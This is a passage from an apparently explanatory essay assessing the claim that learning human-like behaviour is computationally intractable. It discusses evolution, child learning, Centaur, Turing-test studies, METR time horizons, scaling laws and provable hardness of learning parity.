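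Three of the six authors had already considered evolution in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), which examined theories of how people can make good decisions quickly. One describes the mind as a toolbox of simple rules, each of which uses only a few cues. Another divides the mind into many specialised modules, and a third holds that people make the best use of limited time and effort. In all three, evolution has already solved the hard problem of designing a mind that runs fast.

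The researchers defined that work as a mathematical problem. Its input is a set of situations, the way the organism perceives them, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of possible minds. The task is to find a mind in the class whose actions score well enough on average without requiring too many resources. They proved that this problem is NP-hard for all three theories, by reduction from a puzzle that gives a list of three-person groups and asks whether some of them together include every person exactly once. Even choosing the cues for one simple rule can require a large search. If an organism perceives 100 yes-or-no cues and a rule uses ten, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them.

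They also found that a mind which always picks the best action is easy to evolve. A short program can try every combination of actions and possible situations and choose the action with the highest expected value. Evolution would only have to supply this program, but the organism would then make decisions far too slowly, so the difficulty would only move from evolution to the individual.

Rich and colleagues model evolution as a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection. They argue that such a process, even with its randomness, cannot exceed the limits on tractable computation, and that adding cultural evolution does not change this.

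But their proofs have the same limitation as the Ingenia Theorem. The input may contain any situations and any scores, so the proofs show that some environments are hard to adapt to, but not that Earth was one of them. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world must be "friendly", meaning that it tends to present solvable tasks, perhaps to evolution as well as to individual minds. They call this a direction for research, not yet an explanation. If they are right, a learning system built by engineers also works in that friendly world.

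### Evolution as a weak kind of learning

Valiant, who introduced the definition of learning used earlier, later asked what evolution can achieve in polynomial time. *Evolvability* (2009) treats an organism as a program that responds to conditions, and assumes that some ideal function gives the best response to each. In every generation, its descendants include a limited number of mutants. Their experience gives a rough measure of how often each mutant responds correctly, and one that does noticeably better than its ancestor can replace it. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class within a polynomial number of generations, using populations of polynomial size.

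For example, suppose the ideal response is to release an enzyme only when three particular chemicals are all present, and each chemical is independently present half the time. An organism that always releases the enzyme is right in 12.5% of cases. Mutations that make the release depend on one, then two, then all three chemicals raise this to 62.5%, 87.5% and 100%. Evolution can find the rule because partial solutions help. Valiant proved that rules of this form, which require several conditions at once, are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally likely.

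He also showed that some easily learned functions are not evolvable. One example is the class of rules for whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even. With 100 random bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ of these rules, and any candidate program can match at most 2,500 of them more than 51% of the time. Nearly every mutant therefore scores about 50%, so selection has no basis for favoring one over another. A learner that sees individual examples can find the rule by elimination, as with Hirahara's encrypted shares when the learner may write a long program.

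In Valiant's theory, evolution is weaker than learning from examples. Any evolvable class of functions is also learnable in polynomial time under the same conditions, because a learner can use its examples to simulate the selection of mutants. If human mental abilities evolved in this way, the functions that selection favoured belong to a learnable class.

This is some evidence against intractability, but nobody has shown that human abilities belong to an evolvable class. The classes Valiant proved evolvable are very simple. Also, the ideal function in his theory is whatever helps an organism survive, while Dr. Ingenia's examples show what people do, including much that they learned during their lives.

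### A child as a learner

Children are a more direct counterexample because they do roughly what Dr. Ingenia is trying to do. A child observes how people behave in many situations and comes to behave like a person. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, the newborn brain runs a learning method, and Dr. Ingenia may use any method. So at least one method can learn human behaviour with a realistic amount of time and data.

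Children's success at learning human behaviour does not contradict the Ingenia Theorem, since a child would presumably fail on encrypted shares. But it counts against the stronger claim that no feasible learner can succeed on human behaviour. A defender of that claim can reply that nobody knows the child's method and that finding it may be intractable. The difficulty would then lie in the search for a learner, which the theorem does not address.

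Children also need little data. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by early adolescence. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the 100 million.

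The comparison is imperfect because a child also sees and touches things and can ask questions, while the models learn facts, programming languages and dozens of human languages that no child knows. Models can also learn from less text. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the best entries trained on at most 100 million words but outscored some models trained on trillions, though only on tests of grammar and basic language understanding. In 2024, the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher, so extra computation can partly make up for a shortage of data.

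People sometimes take the gap between children and models as a sign that machine learning needs an impossible amount of data. In a 2023 newspaper article, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors contrasted statistical engines with a child who acquires language from "minuscule data". Guerzhoy suggests reading this as a claim that children can learn language because of innate structure, while language models cannot reach human level from any feasible amount of text.

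Children see only a tiny share of the possible situations, so their success at learning language points to a strong inductive bias. If every possible learner needed exponentially many examples of language, children would never learn to talk. They learn from little data, which shows that a suitable bias exists. Language models need more data than children do, and this suggests that the models' bias fits language less well.

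Researchers disagree about where the child's bias comes from. Chomsky has long argued that the speech children hear contains too little information for them to work out its grammar, so some of their grammatical knowledge must be innate. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has a rival account, described in a review published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. She agrees that people have structures that shape their thinking, but holds that people build these structures through general processes of association and pass them on by cultural learning. If she is right, some of the bias comes from other people, and a machine might acquire it from them too.

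If the bias is mostly genetic, its size is limited. The genome's six billion bits would fit in 750 megabytes, although they only work inside a living cell. Qwen3's training data, stored as plain text, has more than 200,000 times as many bits. So neither a child's inherited advantage nor the amount of data that might replace it is exponentially large. This comparison does not show that the text contains the right information, or that a learner could extract it in a reasonable time.

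## What language models show about the claim

Van Rooij and colleagues believe that today's AI systems already support their theorem because these systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". That standard is a margin over chance, averaged over situations drawn from D, so researchers can try to measure whether a system meets it.

The claim is hard to defend if taken literally. Even a single stock reply can beat random typing, and a chatbot that answers in relevant, grammatical sentences beats it by far more. The claim is more interesting if a program has to choose among responses that all look sensible, because random guessing then does fairly well.

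### Predicting people's choices

Many psychology experiments offer choices of this kind. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected the records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They used this text to train Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything earlier in the session. This additional training took about five days on a single processor and produced a model they named Centaur.

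They trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, so a model that gives a probability of 0.8 to the choice a person made scores −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Lower scores are better. They also tested Centaur on experiments absent from its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task's story with magic carpets, another added a third option to a gambling task, and a third used logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The last column below gives the score for assigning every option equal probability.

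| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised psychological model | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.69 with two options |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | 1.61 with five options |

On new participants, Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice the person made. Llama did better than guessing between two options even before it had trained on these records. The results on the logic questions are less clear. LSAT questions normally have five options, and if these did too, giving every option the same probability would score slightly better than Centaur. Centaur could still pick the right option more often than chance if it is overconfident when it is wrong, but the average score doesn't show whether it does.

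These scores don't exactly match the disputed paper's criterion, which accepts any behaviour that a person might display. If some people press the left button and others the right, either choice counts as human-like, so random guessing succeeds 100% of the time and no program can beat it. The formal definition excludes such situations. Binz and colleagues used a stricter test than the definition requires, in which Centaur had to predict which button a particular person pressed.

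Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) are among Centaur's many critics. Their paper, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole series of choices. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds and switches once, after the better machine stops paying. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it never switches when it plays by itself.

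The researchers therefore let Centaur respond to its own earlier choices. When the better machine became the worse one, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the same machine to the end. The comparison here was with a standard learning model, not with people. In another gambling task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. It also did worse than people at sorting cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning, keeping old rules too long and abandoning correct ones too often.

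Binz and colleagues had reported better results from their own simulations. In the exploration task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. The two findings are compatible, because players can earn similar totals with different patterns of choices. Namazova and colleagues give good reason not to use Centaur as a substitute for human participants. But Dr. Ingenia's program only has to respond to situations drawn from D, which include what real people did up to that point, and Centaur does that kind of prediction well.

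Others suspect that Centaur predicts well for the wrong reasons. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always press J, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the sequence of buttons pressed, it beat them on two.

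Centaur did better with the original text than with any altered version, so it makes some use of the text. Liu and Ding think it also exploits simple regularities, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but the theorem's low standard doesn't require understanding, and a program that beats chance by predicting that people will repeat their choices meets it.

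A better defence of van Rooij and colleagues is that laboratory tasks are a poor sample of D. Binz and colleagues' data come mostly from experiments on learning and decision-making, mostly with participants from rich Western countries, and exclude anything that cannot be written as text. Laboratory behaviour can also mislead. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) cites research in which mice needed about 10,000 trials to reach 67% accuracy on a standard two-choice task, but learned their way through a maze with 63 junctions after about ten rewards.

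In a footnote to the preprint of their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest allow for results like Centaur's. They grant that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" and deny only that the systems can do so across the whole range of human cognition. However, the low standard is an average over D, so a program could meet it by beating chance on such tasks and equalling chance elsewhere, as long as those tasks' share of human situations doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get longer.

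Ordinary writing covers much more of human life than button presses do, and at each point in a text we can see what the writer wrote next. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked people and language models to guess how passages from the internet continued. The people did consistently worse than even fairly small models. People have little practice at this task, and guessing someone's next word is different from holding a conversation. But it is hard to see how a program that predicts human writing better than humans do could fail to beat chance.

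### Passing for a person

Predicting the next word doesn't show that a program can keep up a human-like conversation. The usual test is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of rounds when it was prompted to adopt a particular persona. They took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in 23%.

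*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts to test automated judges, describes the experiment. Each of the 284 participants completed eight five-minute rounds as either a judge or a witness. Judges saw their conversations with the person and the machine side by side. Afterwards, participants reported their age, their knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots, none of which was consistently related to how well they did.

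Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had found no difference between it and a person, they would have chosen it about half the time, so they were responding to a difference but mistook it for a sign of being human. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can fool people for five minutes, which van Rooij and colleagues don't deny.

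*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model met the researchers' preregistered criterion. But 36 games are too few to show that judges were guessing, because judges who were right two-thirds of the time in the long run could plausibly have produced this result.

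Some systems are easier to tell from people. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), AI systems wrote messages more than three times as long as people's on average, so message length was a good clue. Because developers can fix this by asking for shorter messages, it shows only that those particular systems were easy to recognise.

### Whether careful tests expose every imitation

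Van Rooij and colleagues expected AI systems to produce impressive results, but predicted that rigorous tests would quickly show that the systems behave "qualitatively differently from humans". They also predicted that the systems would be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improved. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the prediction about tests in 2026, writing that decoys are "not hard to unmask" through careful tests or even common-sense questions.

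Careful tests have found many differences between language models and people. Science (2025), summarising its news story about Centaur, mentions critics who found that the model could recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* likewise reports "wildly implausible behaviour" in response to simple changes and absurd instructions. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) tested language models on a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Nearly all the advanced methods tested failed to reproduce how often people choose each amount.

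None of these failures shows that a system falls short of the low standard. In the money game, any amount that people sometimes request counts as human-like, even if the program always requests the same one. Critics also choose questions they expect models to answer badly, while the theorem's criterion averages over ordinary situations. If such questions make up one situation in a thousand, a program that fails all of them loses at most a tenth of a percentage point.

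Small differences can also add up over a long conversation. Suppose each word a person writes is, on average, 1.05 times as likely to come from a person as from the program. A judge learns almost nothing from one word. After 1,000 words, the factor is 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²¹, and a judge who knew all these probabilities could identify the person with near certainty. So even if van Rooij and colleagues are right that careful tests can distinguish every current system from a person, they could be wrong that these systems fail the low standard.

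In the 2024 paper, they tell anyone who finds an AI very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". This is sensible advice for researchers, but as a prediction about careful tests it cannot turn out false, because any test a system passes is then counted as not critical enough.

Researchers could agree in advance on what counts as evidence. For the low standard, they could pick recorded conversations at random and show a program two possible next remarks, the real one and one that the same speaker made in another conversation. A program that only guessed would average 50% and have at most a 1% chance of reaching 55% on 922 conversations, so a higher score would be good evidence against the claim that current systems fail. For the claim that decoys are easy to unmask, the critics could choose the judges, the questions and the time limit before seeing any answers. If their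 judges still did no better than chance over several hundred games, the claim would be in serious doubt.

Neither experiment would cover all of human life. Carvalho and Lampinen, who prefer models built on a theory to ones like Centaur, suggest extending such tests gradually by asking the same model to predict behaviour in increasingly natural settings that are new to both the model and the participants. If a model did well at each stage, it would become harder to dismiss its success as confined to clearly bounded tasks.

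### Longer tasks

Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up" to situations of human complexity. The best-known measurements of progress on longer tasks come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

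METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that. The measurements therefore show a large increase up to 16 hours but give little information about how much further newer models have gone.

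If "performance" means completing tasks, this counts against the prediction, because tasks that take people a working day usually involve more information and more steps than tasks that take a few minutes. But a model can complete a task without behaving like a person. METR would count a repaired program as a success even if no programmer would have thought of the repair, or if the model worked through the night without its work getting worse. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about human-likeness, which time horizons don't measure.

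The horizons alone also don't show how fast the required resources grow. If developers needed four times as much computing power each time the horizon doubled, computing power would grow with the square of the task's length, which is polynomial. It would grow exponentially if every extra hour multiplied the requirement by the same factor. Telling these apart requires comparing the horizons with the resources that went into each model.

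A success rate of 50% is also too low for many purposes. If a model completes 16-hour tasks half the time, and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute, it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real mistakes may not be spread so evenly, so the actual length may differ.

### What better performance costs in data

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their result fits the observation that developers are running out of good training data. Data costs are indeed steep. Researchers who train language models of different sizes usually find that the average error in predicting text follows a power law:

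L = E + B/Dᵇ

Here D is the amount of training text, not the distribution from the theorem. L is the model's average negative log-likelihood, the measure used for Centaur. E is the part of L that more text would not remove, partly because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write. The other part, B/Dᵇ, shrinks as D grows. Halving it requires 2^(1/b) times as much text.

| Exponent b | Data needed to halve this part | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
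|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.28 | 12 times | 3,700 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

The first two rows match how the standard bounds for finite classes depend on the error rate, with and without a perfect program in the class. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated an exponent of 0.28 for its language models. If the same exponent held for Qwen3, halving the part of its error that depends on data would take about 430 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion.

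This takes a lot of data, but the amount grows polynomially, roughly as the 3.6th power of the improvement when the exponent is 0.28. The formula also leaves out n, the length of the situations. It describes the resources needed to become more accurate on one source of text, while van Rooij and colleagues make a claim about the resources needed to handle longer and longer situations.

Headlines about exponential data came from a different pattern. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied models that connect pictures with text. They compared how often various concepts appeared in the training data with how well the models handled each one. Performance improved by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples was multiplied by the same factor. If ten times as many examples add ten percentage points, going from 60% to 90% takes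 1,000 times as many.

The data requirement here is exponential in the number of percentage points gained, so accuracy grows logarithmically with data. This is different from needing data exponential in n. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that starts at 50% and gains ten points with each tenfold increase in data could continue the pattern for at most five increases. The study also describes image models from several years ago and doesn't show that every possible learner would follow the same curve.

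Coveney and Succi (2025) argue more generally, in *The wall confronting large language models*, that the exponents in scaling laws are so small that language models cannot feasibly become reliable enough for science. The last row of the table shows why this is a reasonable worry. If an important kind of error falls with an exponent of 0.1, a developer needs ten billion times as much data to cut it to a tenth. No such supply exists, so the developer would fail even though the data requirement grows only polynomially.

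The argument depends on the exponent staying small, but a measured exponent can change with the learner and the data. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues showed in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that a learner that selects the most useful examples can in theory improve faster than a power law, and observed faster improvement in some image experiments. Scaling laws describe the learners people have tried, so they cannot rule out such improvements the way a proved lower bound for every learner would.

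Developers can also make a system more reliable, without reducing its average error on text, by having it attempt a problem several times and testing each answer. If each attempt fails one time in ten, the failures are independent, and the test catches every wrong answer, all three of three attempts will fail on only one problem in 1,000. This works best for problems such as programming, where a computer can run the tests. It helps much less when attempts fail for the same reason or when nobody can check the answer, and Coveney and Succi's worry is harder to dismiss in those cases.

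## Learning tasks that are provably hard, and what makes them easier

Mathematicians have proved exponential lower bounds for a few precisely specified tasks. Unlike scaling laws, these bounds cover whole families of learners, including ones nobody has built. The standard example is parity, the kind of odd-or-even rule that cannot evolve in Valiant's theory. The input is a string of n random bits, and the output indicates whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. The learner has to use examples to find the right subset among 2ⁿ possibilities, or at least predict the output for new strings.

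### Learning from averages

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defined a kind of learner that never sees individual examples. It can query any yes-or-no property of an example and its label, such as whether the first bit equals the label. It receives the share of all examples for which the answer is yes minus the share for which it is no, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. An efficient learner of this kind makes a polynomial number of queries that are quick to evaluate, and 1/τ must also be polynomial.

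Kearns found that such learners can handle practically every class of functions that anyone then knew how to learn in polynomial time, with the notable exception of parity. They also cope with wrong labels, since random mistakes change the averages in a predictable way.

Averages give little information about parity because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. For n = 3, the parity of bits 1 and 2 differs from the parity of bits 2 and 3 exactly when bits 1 and 3 differ, so the two parities agree on 000, 010, 101 and 111 and disagree on the other four strings. The split is even for any two different subsets of bits, because some bit belongs to only one of them. Flipping that bit changes one parity but not the other, so the inputs fall into pairs with one agreement and one disagreement in each.

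A guess that gets 99 out of 100 bits right thus matches the labels no better than a coin toss. The learner can also ask about functions that aren't parities. Suppose it asks how often the label equals the majority of the three bits. The correct reply depends on the hidden subset:

| Hidden subset | Inputs on which label equals majority | Reply | Reply squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bits | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
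| Any single bit (three subsets) | 6 of 8 | 1/2 | 1/4 each |
| Any two bits (three subsets) | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All three bits | 2 of 8 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

The squares of the replies for the eight subsets add up to 1. The same holds for every yes-or-no function of the input and every n, because the parities behave like perpendicular axes and the replies like coordinates along them. At most 1/τ² subsets can therefore have a reply of magnitude τ or more. Zero is an acceptable reply for all the others, so an unlucky learner rules out at most 1/τ² subsets with each question. More complicated questions about the input and the label reveal no more.

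*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives the exact bound. A learner that never uses a tolerance smaller than τ needs at least (2ⁿτ² − 1)/2 queries to predict parity noticeably better than chance. With n = 100 and τ = 0.01, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ queries, which would take two billion years at a billion queries a second. The bound falls to zero if τ is as small as 1/2⁵⁰, but estimating an average that precisely takes about 2¹⁰⁰ random examples. The proof does not assume P ≠ NP, because it only bounds how much the learner can find out from each reply.

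This matters for AI because neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which also relies on averages. It repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that most reduces its average error, and that direction, the gradient, is an average over examples. Methods that receive only approximate gradients are therefore statistical-query learners, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains. For parity, the gradient is almost the same whichever subset determines the labels. A computer rounds differences below its precision to zero, and *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) notes that gradient descent gets stuck when the whole gradient is rounded to zero.

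### Solving for the hidden subset

A learner that looks at individual examples can find the subset by Gaussian elimination, the equation-solving method that also handles Hirahara's encrypted shares when the program may be long. Let s₁ be 1 if bit 1 belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it doesn't, and define s₂ and s₃ in the same way. Suppose the examples are 110 with the label "odd", 011 with "odd" and 111 with "even". Each one is an equation:

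1. s₁ + s₂ is odd.
2. s₂ + s₃ is odd.
3. s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even.

Subtracting the first equation from the third shows that s₃ is odd, so s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The hidden subset consists of bits 1 and 3.

When n = 100, a set of 110 random examples determines the subset with a probability above 99.9%. A method that combines individual examples can then solve the equations in about a million steps, or a millisecond, while an averaging method would take two billion years. The exponential bound applies to one family of methods and depends on barring them from looking at single examples.

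Even neural networks can sometimes get around the bound. Stochastic gradient descent updates the network after one example or a small batch, so it can pick up details that would be lost in an average over all examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) cites a proof that this method can learn parities, given sufficiently accurate gradients and a very particular choice of network.

But elimination fails if some labels are wrong. If one label in ten is wrong, a set of 100 examples is free of errors only about once in 38,000 draws. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives a method for noisy parity whose running time grows slightly more slowly than an exponential, roughly like 2^(n/log n). Reyzin reports a widespread belief that no efficient method exists, and cryptographers have proposed encryption schemes based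 on variants of the problem. However, nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard for every learner.

### Hardness without a limit on the output

Hardness results that apply to every fast learning algorithm depend on an unproven assumption. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, assumed that certain public-key encryption systems are secure. In such a system, Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, but only she has the secret that makes decryption quick.

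An eavesdropper, Eve, can generate as many examples of decryption as she likes by encrypting messages of her choice with Alice's public encryption program. Each example pairs an encrypted message with its correct decryption. If a fast learner could generalise from these pairs, Eve could use it to read messages that other people send to Alice. So if the system is secure, no such learner exists, even though Alice's private decryption program is short and decrypts every message quickly.

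Kearns and Valiant's result covers improper learning, so it holds even when Eve's learner may output any program that runs in polynomial time. By contrast, a learner that may write its rule in a different form can solve Pitt and Valiant's NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Kearns and Valiant's result also holds for learners that only need to predict slightly better than guessing, which is close to Dr. Ingenia's low standard.

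They showed that, if encryption is secure, several simple-looking classes are infeasible to learn, including logical formulas and threshold circuits of fixed depth, which resemble simplified neural networks. One of their assumptions is that no polynomial-time method can factor certain large numbers. This rules out polynomial-time learners but doesn't show that learning takes exponential time, since the fastest known factoring methods take less than that. Like the Ingenia Theorem, the result doesn't show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

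### Showing the learner the intermediate steps

If each example includes intermediate steps, parity becomes easy to learn, even for methods based on averages. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studied parities whose hidden subset contains half the input bits. For a 32-bit input, each example has 15 labels instead of one: the parity of each of eight pairs of hidden bits, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight, and finally of all 16.

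With only the final label, a learner has to find one subset among about 600 million, and a nearly correct guess looks no better than a completely wrong one. With all 15 labels, the learner never has to consider more than 1,035 pairs of values for any label, because each label depends on just two earlier values. The right pair predicts its label every time and a wrong pair does so half the time, so even a rough average is enough to tell them apart.

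Wies and colleagues proved this for a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. With the intermediate labels, the network can reach any chosen error rate α after a number of gradient updates polynomial in n and 1/α. Without them, for nearly every hidden subset and any constant ε above zero, full gradient descent needs a number of updates exponential in n to bring a neural network's error rate down to 1/2 − ε.

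They also tested Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. Their network was the size of BERT-base, Google's 2018 language model. When trained on 32-bit inputs with only the final label, it had learned nothing after more than two million steps. It learned the same task easily when given the intermediate labels.

Their positive result extends to every function that a polynomial-time program can compute. Such a program consists of small logical operations, and if every example shows the result of each operation, a network can learn the function in polynomial time. Some of these functions cannot be learned quickly from inputs and outputs alone if encryption is secure. The result gives mathematical support to Guerzhoy's remark that written intermediate steps may make human behaviour easier to learn.

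However, a person or program has to supply those steps, and for parity it must already know the hidden subset. The theorem also requires a number of intermediate labels that grows with n, and Wies and colleagues left open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved similar results for a one-layer Transformer that uses chain of thought, meaning it writes out intermediate results before its answer. They considered three ways of training it, with k as the number of hidden bits.

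1. The learner receives only final labels, and k is a fixed fraction of n. If the sample is exponentially large and the gradients contain tiny errors, a polynomial number of gradient requests leaves the learner almost no better than one that never commits to either answer. For samples of polynomial size, Kim and Suzuki could prove only a weaker, polynomial lower bound.

2. The learner receives intermediate labels, and each step in training starts from the correct earlier results. This is called teacher forcing. A single gradient update is then enough, with a number of examples that grows slightly faster than n².

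3. The learner builds on its own earlier results instead, and checks its chain on extra unlabelled strings so that it can discard steps that follow from uninformative ones. It then needs log₂ k updates, or five if k = 32. Training still compares every step with the correct intermediate label, so someone still has to provide those labels.

The lower bound in the first case assumes that the errors in the gradient are particularly harmful, which ordinary rounding errors need not be. Kim and Suzuki point out that the earlier theorem they built on also holds only for certain errors, although Wies and colleagues had stated it more generally.

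Kim and Suzuki trained small Transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. With 32 hidden bits, a model trained only on final labels never did better than guessing. A model trained on the intermediate labels but left to build on its own mistakes learned some of the steps but still failed on the final answer. Models trained with teacher forcing or with consistency checks solved the task. Intermediate labels helped only when training also stopped early mistakes from spreading.

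### Feedback other than random examples

Developers can also let the learner choose an input and ask for its label, rather than relying on random examples. This is called a membership query. For parity on three bits, the label of 100 shows whether bit 1 is in the hidden subset, and the labels of 010 and 001 do the same for bits 2 and 3. For n bits, the learner can find the whole subset with n queries, without solving any equations.

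Choosing the inputs doesn't always help this much. Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows, under assumptions like Kearns and Valiant's, that logical formulas and several other classes remain infeasible to learn even with membership queries. The proof relies on encryption that stays secure when an attacker can choose encrypted messages and see them decrypted.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries responses and receives a reward for good ones. The reward is checkable if a program can compute it, for example by testing whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. In a yes-or-no task, such a reward gives the same information as a label. If the learner uses only average rewards for its final answers, it is making statistical queries, so the lower bound for parity still applies.

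For longer outputs, a reward can be less informative than an example. A learner that guesses 20 yes-or-no steps at random gets them all right about once in a million attempts, and the reward for a failed attempt doesn't show which step was wrong. But a checker can judge any number of attempts, even at problems nobody has solved. If it checks each step separately, it also provides the kind of intermediate feedback that makes parity easy.

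Code execution is different because it needn't involve outside information. A neural network that struggles to learn parity by gradient descent could write a short program for Gaussian elimination and run it on the examples. It would no longer be learning from averages alone. Dr. Ingenia may already use any method, including writing and running programs. Code execution therefore does not change her formal problem unless the code gives her access to something new, such as a database or a laboratory instrument.

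The learner in the AI-by-Learning problem receives only random examples from D, without membership queries or external rewards. Adding these would not make the Ingenia Theorem false, as long as D can be any source. Whoever constructs Hirahara's encrypted examples chooses all the keys, so they can quickly answer queries about any situation the source produces and check any proposed response. A fast learner that used this feedback would still solve the puzzle about the safe.

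Nobody has a corresponding proof for human behaviour, and the extra feedback could help considerably. Developers can ask people how they would respond to situations that are rare in existing data, or reward a system for proofs and programs that work. However, rewarding correct answers trains a system to give them even where most people would be wrong, so it may not make the system more human-like.

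### Learning to be right on every input

Most results about learning allow the learned program a few errors. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), by György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that systems for deductive reasoning should instead aim to be right on every input, a goal called exact learning that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. Standard training aims for a low average error on inputs like those in the training data. But a general-purpose system will also meet inputs from sources its developers cannot predict, and it can do well on every source only if it is right on every input.

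Learning a rule exactly from random examples can take an extremely large number of them. Suppose a learner has to compare two 50-bit numbers and doesn't know whether the rule is "the first is larger" or "the first is at least as large". The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens on average once in 2⁵⁰ random pairs. Until such a pair turns up, both rules fit every example.

György and colleagues prove a general version. If two possible rules disagree on a fraction p of inputs, and the learner sees fewer than 1/(2p) examples, then it has at least a 1/4 chance of failing to identify at least one of the rules when that rule is the correct one. In the case of the two numbers, the learner therefore needs at least about 560 trillion examples to identify the rule reliably. Yet a learner that chose the wrong rule would make an error in fewer than one comparison in a quadrillion.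 The number of examples needed is exponential only because the learner must get every comparison right.

This theorem still allows a learner to do well on one of the two rules. György and colleagues get a result about a particular rule by considering learners with symmetries. A standard multilayer network with random starting values learns equally well whatever the order of the input bits and whichever answer counts as "yes". Swapping the two numbers and reversing every label turns "at least as large" into "larger", so the network learns both rules equally well. It therefore needs hundreds of trillions of examples to learn either one reliably. A similar result applies to Transformers.

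Unlike the Ingenia Theorem, the result is about a specific task and gives an explicit number of examples. But it does so by excluding learners with a useful bias. A learner that chooses "at least as large" whenever both rules fit could learn that rule from far fewer examples.

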